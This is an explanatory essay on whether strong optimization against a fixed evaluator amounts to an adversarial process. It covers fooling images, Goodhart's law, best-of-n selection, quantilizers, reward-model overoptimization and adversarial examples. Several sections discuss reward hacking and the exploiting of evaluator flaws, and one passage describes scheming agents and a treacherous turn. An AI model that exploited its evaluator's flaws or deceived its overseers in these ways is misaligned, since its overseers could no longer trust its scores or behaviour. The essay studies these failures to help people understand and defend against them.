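# Is strong search against a fixed evaluator adversarial without a scheming agent?

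## The question and the terms it uses

In much of machine learning, someone who wants a certain kind of result builds an evaluator to score candidates, then runs a search for candidates that score well. The score is nearly always an approximation of what the person wanted, so a strong enough search may return a candidate that scores well only because the evaluator is wrong about it. People who work on AI safety disagree about how to describe that outcome. Some call the search an adversary and conclude that the evaluator has to withstand attack. Others reply that a search procedure can't be an adversary because it doesn't want anything.

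The best-known case comes from image recognition. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that AlexNet would score highly. AlexNet is a neural network trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. For each class, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as its confidence that the image belongs there. In one version of the experiment, a program started from random static images of 256 by 256 pixels. It repeatedly picked an image, altered some of the pixels at random, ran the result through AlexNet, and kept it for any class where it beat the best score so far. After 20,000 generations, the program had found images that AlexNet scored at 0.99 or higher for 45 of the classes. One of those classes was the peacock, according to Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s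 in These Simple Pictures* (2015), and the winning image looks like television static.

Nguyen and colleagues were not trying to fool AlexNet. They write that they had hoped for recognizable images, and they had some reason to. On the website PicBreeder, people had evolved many recognizable pictures by picking the ones they liked, using an encoding that favors symmetry and repetition over static. AlexNet often labeled those pictures as people did. When the researchers used AlexNet instead of people to select pictures, the search mostly produced tidy patterns that hardly anyone would name correctly without a hint, such as wavy orange and blue lines for a starfish, even though the same encoding could produce recognizable pictures.

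### Terms

An *evaluator* is anything that assigns scores to candidates, such as a formula, a test suite, a person or a trained model like AlexNet. The *score* U is what the evaluator assigns, here AlexNet's confidence that an image shows a peacock. The *true value* V is what the evaluator's designer wanted to measure, here whether the image does show a peacock. An *exploit* is a candidate, like the static, whose score U is far above its true value V because of a flaw in the evaluator. According to Slate, Jeff Clune guessed that AlexNet had learned to recognize short runs of colored pixels that are common in peacock photographs, and that one such run was enough for it to classify an image as a peacock even with no bird in it.

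A *search* is any process that generates candidates and keeps those with higher scores. Examples include drawing a hundred samples and keeping the best one, evolution, and the planning of an agent that compares possible actions before it acts. Gradient ascent is a search that repeatedly nudges a candidate in the direction that raises its score fastest. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent and got mostly unrecognizable images at 99.99% confidence. *Search pressure* is how strongly a search selects, which one can measure by counting the candidates it tries for each one it keeps. A search is *blind* if it has no model of the evaluator as something to fool and no aim beyond the score. The evolutionary program was blind in this sense and received only numbers from AlexNet.

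A *fixed* evaluator does not change in response to the search run against it, which rules out collecting the exploits, labelling them as mistakes and retraining. Nguyen and colleagues tried such retraining, with mixed results. They added 9,000 fooling images to the photographs as an extra class, trained a new network, and ran an evolutionary search against it. The median confidence the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining failed with a smaller network that reads handwritten digits. They trained fifteen of these in sequence, each new one on images that had fooled its predecessors, and the search still reached a median confidence of 99.15% against the last. Each network was fixed while the search ran against it, so the argument about strong search applies to each run separately. An evaluator that someone keeps correcting may fare much better, as the photograph result suggests.

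"Fixed" also excludes searches that raise their scores by altering the evaluator. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, discusses an AI system that is supposed to satisfy human preferences but changes its evaluator by giving people a drug that makes their preferences easier to satisfy. The peacock static, by contrast, did not change AlexNet. A person can also serve as a fixed evaluator, but only while their standards stay the same.

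An *adversarial example* is an input constructed by search so that a model misjudges it, often by making a tiny change to an ordinary input. Many researchers use the term only for inputs made by tiny changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) start from an image in the dataset and shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, in whichever direction most increases the model's error. The peacock static was not made from an ordinary photograph, so it falls under their separate heading of "rubbish class" examples, which are inputs that belong to none of the classes. They also fed 10,000 samples of random noise to one digit-reading network, without any search, and the network assigned a probability above 50% to some digit for 98% of them.

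Adversarial examples and exploits overlap but are not the same. A stop sign altered so that a classifier misses it is an adversarial example, but it is not an exploit, because its score for "stop sign" is too low and an exploit requires a score that is too high.

The word "adversarial" usually implies an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sets out the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and excludes flaws that cause failures without adversarial use. (It also reports that machine learning systems remain vulnerable to attack, so the 2014 results were not a quirk of early networks.) Under this terminology, the peacock static was not an attack when the evolutionary program produced it. It would become one if somebody submitted the same file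 to get past an image filter, even though the pixels and the flaw would be the same.

A *scheming agent* is an AI system that knowingly deceives its overseers to pursue its own goals. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves as intended during training while planning to take control after deployment. Such an agent needs a *rival aim* W (a goal different from V), some understanding of its overseers, and a reason to hide W from them, none of which the program that mutated static had.

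A blind search could still find a schemer. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough space of candidates is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies, so a search over computer programs, for example, might return one. In that case the adversary is what the search found. The peacock case raises a different possibility, that the search itself is adversarial even when everything it finds is inert, like a picture.

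### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms in a 2017 post, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed them more carefully in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the true goal, V, and therefore accepts every state of the world whose proxy score, U, is above some threshold.

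In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for a noisy score also selects for the noise. Suppose U = V + noise, where U is the score and V is the true value. Candidates with high scores tend to have both high value and positive noise, so their V is on average lower than their U. If value and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average in value. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, so the method helps, but the team will play worse than someone who equated height with ability would expect.

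In *extremal Goodhart*, selecting for extreme scores leads to cases where the usual link between score and value no longer holds. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, V = U + x when U is at or below some level a, and V = U + y when U is above it. Someone who has only seen scores below a can learn x perfectly and know nothing about y. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for, so its readings stop predicting storm damage. The peacock static looks like this kind too. AlexNet is a decent evaluator on photographs, where its top guess among 1,000 classes is right about 57% of the time, but static is very different from photographs.

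*Causal Goodhart* happens when the score U and the value V are correlated but U does not cause V, so raising U does not change V. For example, people carry umbrellas on rainy days, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, an agent with different goals breaks the link between score and value. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. The number of dead cobras had been a fair proxy for the decline in live ones until the bounty gave people a reason to breed more.

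Manheim and Garrabrant define regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart by how the statistics fail: the score contains noise, selection leaves the familiar range, or the regulator's own intervention breaks the connection between score and goal. These three require only one party. They define adversarial Goodhart by the presence of a second party with other goals, which can cause damage through any of the other three mechanisms. The label "adversarial" therefore identifies who caused the collapse but not how it happened. A blind search that converges on an evaluator's worst errors involves no second party, so on these definitions it counts as extremal, however closely its results resemble an attacker's.

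### The argument in five premises

The case for calling strong search adversarial goes like this.

1. The evaluator has flaws: for some candidates, the score U is far above the true value V.
2. Some of these flawed candidates outscore every good one.
3. The search can reach them.
4. Therefore enough search selects them.
5. This is what an adversary would do.

If all five hold, strong search against a fixed evaluator is adversarial, whether or not anything in the search intends to deceive. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, a well-known statement of the core idea, compares a powerful optimizer to a genie granting a wish. The genie looks for very large values of U, without malice or any aim of finding loopholes, but those values occur disproportionately where U exceeds V.

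Premises 1 to 4 are open to proof and experiment. A mathematician can ask whether evaluators of a given type must have flaws, and an experimenter can run the search and examine the results. The first premise does not imply the second or the third. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies, and he gives a case where it does little harm. In that case, score and value are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions. The score then overstates the winner's value, but picking the highest score is still the best available way to get high value.

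The peacock experiment supports the premises unevenly. It clearly shows that AlexNet has flaws, but it is weaker evidence that flawed images outscore every good one, because AlexNet's confidence cannot go above 100% and Nguyen and colleagues found that the evolved patterns reached a median confidence similar to that of natural images. A tie was enough because the program only needed to find high-scoring patterns before it found high-scoring pictures of birds, and the patterns were evidently easier to reach from where it started. Reachability also depended on the type of search. Evolution on raw static reached a median confidence of only 21.6% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, while evolution on patterned images reached 88.1% in a quarter of the time. For most classes, then, that amount of search on raw static produced no convincing exploit.

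Premise 5 is different because it depends on what "adversary" means. Two people can agree about every image the program produced and still disagree about whether it behaved as an adversary, because one thinks an adversary must intend harm and the other cares only about which inputs get selected. This disagreement appears early in an online discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* The opening poster doubts that there is any adversary to worry about unless the designers have already built an unsafe system. One participant replies that the adversary is the agent's own planning, which looks for whatever makes the agent's internal evaluator output the largest number, and flawed inputs do that. Another objects that an agent *could* search for those inputs but has no particular reason to, since it learned to pursue the real goal. Evidence about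 what planning does inside an agent could settle part of this dispute, but the rest is about the definition of "adversary".

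## How selection turns rare scoring errors into chosen outputs

The simplest search draws n candidates at random, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers of language models call this *best-of-n sampling*. A model writes n answers to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The evaluator is often a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Because scores don't influence later draws, one can calculate exactly how often best-of-n returns an exploit.

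### The optimizer's curse

Even an evaluator that is right on average tends to overrate the winner, the candidate it scores highest. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Each score is U = V + error, where V is the candidate's true value, and we assume the error averages zero for candidates of any given value. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate and its value is no higher, so its error is at least as large. The best candidate's error averages zero, because which candidate is best does not depend on the errors. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the search sometimes picks the wrong candidate.

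*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the recommended option should be expected to be worth less than its estimate. This gap grows with the number of options. If every option has a true value of zero and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 among three options, 3.2 among 1,000, and 4.9 among a million.

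The curse alone does not make strong search dangerous. In that example all the candidates are equally good, so the search wastes effort but cannot pick a worse one. More search makes the result worse only if the errors are of a particular kind.

### A flaw of one in a million

Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the evaluator scores every candidate correctly except for one in a million, to which it mistakenly adds 100 points regardless of the candidate's value. A mis-scored candidate will beat any correctly scored one the search could realistically find, so the search will choose a mis-scored candidate whenever it draws at least one. If a share p of candidates are mis-scored and the search draws n candidates independently, the probability of drawing at least one mis-scored candidate is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

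| Candidates drawn | Chance that the winner is a flaw | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.0 |
| 1 million | 63% | 2.0 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1.0 |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 1.5 |
| 1 billion | effectively 100% | 3.2 |

Testing this evaluator on 1,000 candidates would almost certainly reveal no flaws. Up to about 100,000 draws, more search finds better candidates. Beyond that, the search increasingly selects candidates that the evaluator scores too highly, and the average value of the selected candidate falls by three quarters, although nothing in the procedure represents or looks for these errors. The average later recovers because a very long search draws many of these overrated candidates and keeps the most valuable one.

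The result depends heavily on the argument's second premise, that the flaw outscores everything else. Suppose instead that the evaluator has a maximum score, and that flaws reach it but so does one sound candidate in a thousand. If the search breaks ties at random, then among runs where any candidate reaches the maximum, only about one in a thousand returns a flaw, however many candidates the search draws.

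### Selection makes any outcome at most n times as likely

The selected output can be flawed only if at least one of the n draws is flawed. The chance of that is at most n times the chance that a single draw is flawed. This limit holds for any evaluator and any kind of outcome. A rare flaw that gets the top score comes close to the limit. If it has a one in a million chance of appearing in a single draw, its chance of being selected from 1,000 draws is just under one in a thousand.

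Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output. Let F be the chance that a random draw scores no higher than that output, and G the chance that it scores lower. If no two outputs share a score, the probability is F^n − G^n. Since F and G lie between 0 and 1, this is at most n(F − G), which is n times the output's original probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a more general bound on a family of measures of how far selection shifts a distribution. The measure at one end of the family is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability rises, and its bound is log n.

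Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same arithmetic to design a type of AI agent called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so expected harm also rises to at most 1/q times its base level. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the limit is 10 times the base level when picking from the top 10% and 100 times when picking from the top 1%. Best-of-100 has the same limit as the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no strategy with this guarantee gets a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

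The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary actions already carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, a limit of 100 times that risk still allows a one-in-ten chance. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when they choose repeatedly, because the factors multiply. Picking from the top eighth twice can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely. In a more extreme case, a trading program might decide every minute whether to buy or sell one share, while a faulty computer elsewhere records its trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as a program. If the base distribution is a coin flip, selection can at most double the probability of each trade, but doubling it for a million trades in a row could make a harmful program certain.

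None of these limits applies to an adversary who knows where the flaw is. Such a person can submit the flawed candidate on the first attempt, while blind sampling has only a one-in-a-million chance of finding it on each draw. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined outputs that small language models produced with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It allowed about 65,000 runs of the model to estimate each probability. Plain sampling at that budget almost never produced an example. Methods that shifted the sampling toward inputs more likely to produce the chosen output did better.

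Even those methods cannot find some flaws. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Suppose an evaluator gives full marks to any file with one particular hash. No search would find such a file, but someone who produced the hash from their own file could submit that file at once. Strong search can therefore be far less able than an informed attacker to exploit the same fixed evaluator.

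### Why the shape of the error matters

When a candidate scores extremely high, its value, its error, or both are extreme. Which is more likely depends on how quickly extremes become rare in the distributions of value and error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models strong search as accepting only candidates that score above a threshold, then raising that threshold without limit. The paper assumes that errors are independent of value. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value of the accepted candidates falls back to what it was without selection. This happens because a very high score is then most likely to come from an extreme error, which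 carries no information about value. If the tail of the error instead shrinks faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted candidates grows without limit.

That second result offers limited reassurance, as the worked example shows. The error there never exceeds 100 points, so it is as light-tailed as an error can be, and average value does eventually grow. But a search would need more than ten billion candidates to achieve a higher average value than one that stopped at 100,000.

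In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine specific error distributions, also with independent errors. When value lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, harder selection raises value to a plateau. They call this *weak* Goodhart. If the errors instead follow a power law, value rises and then drops sharply to what it would average without selection. They call this *strong* Goodhart, which they define as a negative correlation between score and value among the top scorers.

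The negative correlation arises because power-law errors larger than x exceed it by an average amount proportional to x. A worthless candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so when it does pass, it tends to pass by more. Among candidates that pass, the worst therefore tend to have the highest scores.

For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% may already backfire. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also ran a toy simulation of 100,000 randomly drawn recommendation algorithms, using a score that underestimated how easily users become addicted and had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The algorithm with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best one available had a true value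 of 56,539.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. They also add a category and change the others. Goodhart is *benign* if the correlation among top scorers fades to zero but value still climbs to its maximum, weak if value stalls below its maximum, and strong only if value sinks to its minimum. The same case can therefore have different names in the two papers:

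| Value and error | Effect of ever harder selection on value | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded value, exponential error, independent | Rises to a plateau | Weak | Weak |
| Both normal, value varying more than error | Keeps rising | Very weak (independent case) | Benign |
| Bounded value, power-law error, independent | Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
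| Exponential value, heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where value is low | Sinks to the minimum | Not covered | Strong |

In the last row, value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So one has to know both how heavy the tails are and whether the large errors fall on bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an even worse case of dependence, in which value falls without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, so an audit that measured only their average and variance would find nothing unusual. The only warning sign is that extreme errors are more common among the worst candidates.

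Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open-source reward models assigned to thousands of texts. When an ordinary chat model had written the texts, the scores were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But the reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of value, and they doubt that this holds for reward models.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers repeatedly adjust a language model so that it produces answers a reward model scores highly. As a safeguard, they usually penalize it for drifting from the original model. The penalty is on the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can reach any score, however high, with almost no KL divergence and no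 gain in value.

A limit on KL divergence is weak protection against rare flaws because KL divergence is an average. If a model produces the one-in-a-million flaw 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the flaw is 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. Best-of-n needs about 10,000 draws to return the flaw as often, and its KL divergence is then 8.2. A quantilizer picking from the top 1% can make the flaw at most 100 times as likely.

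### Overoptimization curves

The classic measurements of this effect in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3 models that are now long out of date. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true value. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those comparisons, and then searched against the smaller models with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

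In both cases the true value first rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves for true value were

- best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting point at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so a gentler decline. Making the model that wrote the answers larger did not make it overoptimize more.

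Normally distributed, independent noise cannot produce such a decline, since value would keep rising along with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search moves toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They rule out adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak for it. Because the gold model was itself a reward model, the experiment could not detect mistakes that it shared with the smaller reward models.

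A smaller issue is that the horizontal axis may overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n. Gao and colleagues calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues later proved is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is very unlikely, which is usually true of long answers, so correcting it would probably change the curves little.

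*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four patterns for the true value of the chosen output as selection strengthens. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper also presents a theorem that best-of-n allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. That can't be right as stated, because the one-in-a-million example has two turning points, and capping its values would not remove them. The theorem would hold with an extra condition, such as true value changing direction at most once as the score increases.

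The problem still appears in recent experiments, though often in milder form. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm. At each step, the robot's control model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator with deliberate errors picked one. Over 60 tasks, going from one proposal to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an error-free simulator, the share rose to 49.8%, so the errors removed about half of the benefit.

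Some individual tasks went much worse. For example, the rate of safely handing over a soda fell from 50% with five proposals to 10% with 75, though each rate comes from ten attempts and the researchers picked this task because it showed the effect. Khattar and colleagues found stronger evidence when they allowed only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. As the number of proposals rose from 5 to 75, the number of chosen movements that were actually unsafe rose from 95 to 161, and no filter relying on the same simulator could have caught them.

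Choosing outputs at random, with better odds for higher scores, works somewhat better than always taking the top scorer, and Khalaf and colleagues recommend it as a hedge. In the robot experiment, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one type of simulator error, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% for another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of language model answers that look unusual. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as n grew, while the cautious version kept improving.

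### Groups of evaluators

Another defense is to average several evaluators, in the hope that an answer that fools one won't fool the rest. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the remaining error when a search picks the highest-scoring of K candidates. They assume that the tails of the errors are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, whose variance for the averaged score we can call v. On average, the chosen candidate's score then exceeds its true value by at most √(2v log K), plus any constant bias the evaluators have on that prompt. Its true value also falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice √(2v log K). Raising K from 1,000 to a million increases √(2v log K) by only about 40%.

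This result depends heavily on the assumption about tails. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a much larger shortfall for best-of-n, which can grow roughly as ε√n, where ε² is the average squared error. The two results are compatible. An average squared error of ε² could come from an error of size ε√n on one candidate in n and no error on the others, and n draws have at least a 63% chance of including such a candidate. An evaluator can therefore have a small average error and still fail badly under selection. The winner would look excellent by its score, since the best of n draws outscores a fresh draw up to n times out of n + 1.

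Averaging evaluators reduces v only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging J evaluators reduces v as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of evaluators is equivalent to more than two independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

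The scores alone also can't reveal a mistake that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were that much better. Agreement among the evaluators is therefore no evidence against a shared flaw. Detecting one takes an outside check, such as an exact test of whether an answer is correct.

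In practice, the gains were modest. On grade-school math problems with 32 candidates each, a panel of five evaluators picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single evaluators on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. Afrin and Shihab also devised a certificate that would bound the error on a real task without assuming normal-like tails. With 80 test problems, its bounds were too wide to be useful, and they estimate that useful bounds would require around 100,000 pairs of answers.

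The bounds also cover searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the errors still satisfy the same assumptions given the search's history. That is hard to guarantee for a search that follows the evaluator's gradient toward higher scores.

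## How search finds adversarial inputs to learned models

Most searches against a learned model use the scores of earlier candidates to decide what to try next. They can therefore reach a rare flaw with far fewer candidates than best-of-n sampling, which ignores those scores. The most efficient searches use the model's *gradient*, a list of how fast the score would rise or fall as each input number increases.

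### Gradient search on inputs

Developers train a neural network by computing how its error would change with each of its internal numbers, called weights, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Gradient search on inputs uses the same calculation but changes the input instead:

1. Hold the weights fixed and score an input.
2. Compute how the score would change with each input number.
3. Move each number slightly in the direction that raises the score.
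4. Repeat from the new input.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. Testing them one at a time would take 150,528 evaluations, but one backward pass through the network gives the same information using about as much compute as a few evaluations.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to show how much the direction of a change matters. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and each input may change by 0.01. Someone who knows the gradient can raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the rest. Each change adds 0.001 to the score, for a total of 10. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1.

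One can also work out what other searches would achieve on this model:

| Search | Candidates scored | Typical rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random changes to the whole input | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| Change one input at a time at random, keep the change if the score rises | 10,000 | 5 |
| One gradient step | 1, plus the gradient | 10 |

Only one of the 2^10,000 possible patterns of ups and downs gives the full 10, so random sampling would never find it. The second search, a simple form of *hill climbing*, gets halfway to 10 without access to the gradient, because each score provides information about one weight. So a flaw can be extremely rare among random candidates and still be easy to reach by search. The exception is a flaw that has no effect on the scores until the search hits it, like the file with one particular hash.

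Goodfellow and colleagues tested the gradient step on a linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% but left the digits readable. A neural network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of digits altered by the gradient step. Training on gradient-altered digits instead reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

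*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) attributed neural networks' vulnerability to their behaving too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this for deep networks, whose output is less linear along the gradient-based direction than along a random one. Gradient search handles this nonlinearity by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

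### Small changes and unrestricted search

Researchers use gradient search for two tasks. One is to start from an ordinary input, such as a photograph of a dog, and look for a tiny change that makes the model misjudge it. The other is to look for the highest-scoring input of any kind. The argument about strong search concerns the second task. A model can misjudge slightly altered photographs even if its highest-scoring images are all good, and in that case an unrestricted search would do no harm.

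Tiny changes and unrestricted search also call for different defenses. To defend against tiny changes, a developer can train on altered photographs with their original labels, since an invisible change to a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows. An unrestricted search may return something unlike any labelled example, so somebody has to label it. A commenter on the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) raises this objection to relying on adversarial training for AI systems that search over possible futures, where people's judgments may also be unreliable.

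Nguyen and colleagues produced their fooling images with unrestricted searches. The gradient search started from the average of the training photographs plus a little noise. Adding a penalty that favored less extreme pixel values made the images more recognizable and lowered the confidence slightly. Their main explanation for the fooling images is that a classifier only has to divide the space of images into classes. The region it assigns to peacocks can be far larger than the region occupied by photographs of peacocks, so it can give high confidence to an image deep inside its peacock region that resembles none of those photographs.

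Several networks shared some of the flaws. A second network that differed only in its random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved against the first, though it was rarely as confident. Evolution was also run against the average score of three differently built networks, and after 4,000 generations it had found images scoring at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They also tried hill climbing from a black image, changing one color value of one pixel at a time. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes, with the number of images tried per class.

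| Network | Evolved static, 8,000 tries | Evolved static, 50,000 tries | Hill climbing from black, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The first column uses the same amount of search as the 2014 experiment, which found convincing static for only a few classes. With about six times as much search, static fooled AlexNet for almost every class, so the earlier experiment fell short mostly because it searched too little. Hill climbing changed less than 4% of the image, and the result looks like a black square with scattered colored dots.

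Retraining on fooling images helped much in only one case, cutting the median confidence that evolved static could reach on ResNet-50 from 79.5% to 2.6%. Hill climbing with three times the budget still reached 99.7% on a ResNet-50 retrained separately for that test. These experiments were a weak test of retraining because Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of each network.

AlexNet's score was capped, so fooling images could at best tie with good photographs. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on which good photographs score well below the maximum in practice. One was OpenCLIP, an open version of a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. Real photographs scored 0.27 on average, out of a maximum of 1, against captions such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". Hill climbing from a white image reached 0.33 on average after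 changing 0.3% of the color values. For 94% of the 1,000 classes, the nearly blank image scored higher against its intended caption than against any of the other 999. These results are much better evidence than AlexNet's for the premise that flawed candidates outscore good ones.

The result was less clear for DINOv3, a model trained on images alone. Each image was scored by its similarity to the average of 50 photographs of a class. Nearly blank images had a higher median score than real photographs (0.64 against 0.61) but a lower mean (0.54 against 0.58).

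Networks trained to resist tiny changes to their inputs do better than ordinary networks but still don't match people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined 18 networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. For each class, they generated many images that the network accepted with over 90% confidence and estimated how many independent directions the images varied in. Real photographs of a class varied in about 10 directions. The images that an ordinary network accepted varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and those that the most resistant networks accepted still varied in about 250.

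Salvatore and colleagues argue that this excess explains why a tiny change is enough, since a set that fills nearly all of image space is close to every image. Their method partly produces that link, because each search began from random static and stopped at the first success. An image that needed little change therefore kept most of its original randomness, which raises the estimate. Even so, their searches show that almost any random starting point is close to an image that ordinary networks accept with high confidence.

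### Where the flaws come from

One explanation is that the flaws are leftover errors, too rare to show up in testing but, in high dimensions, close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). They trained a network on 50 million points to tell which of two spheres in 500 dimensions each point came from. The spheres had the same center, and their radii were 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points.

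Gilmer and colleagues confined gradient search to points on the sphere, and it still found errors. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away from a typical point on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions.

They also trained a simpler network whose errors can be calculated exactly. After a million training points, its estimated error rate was at most one in 100 billion, yet most of its 500 learned coefficients were wrong. On a random point, the wrong coefficients almost always average out to the right answer, but someone looking for an error can choose a point where the output depends on just one of them. With 50 million training points, the same network learned every coefficient correctly, so such errors are not inevitable.

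Gilmer and colleagues proved that on high-dimensional spheres, even a small error rate means that most points lie close to an error. Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, says that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

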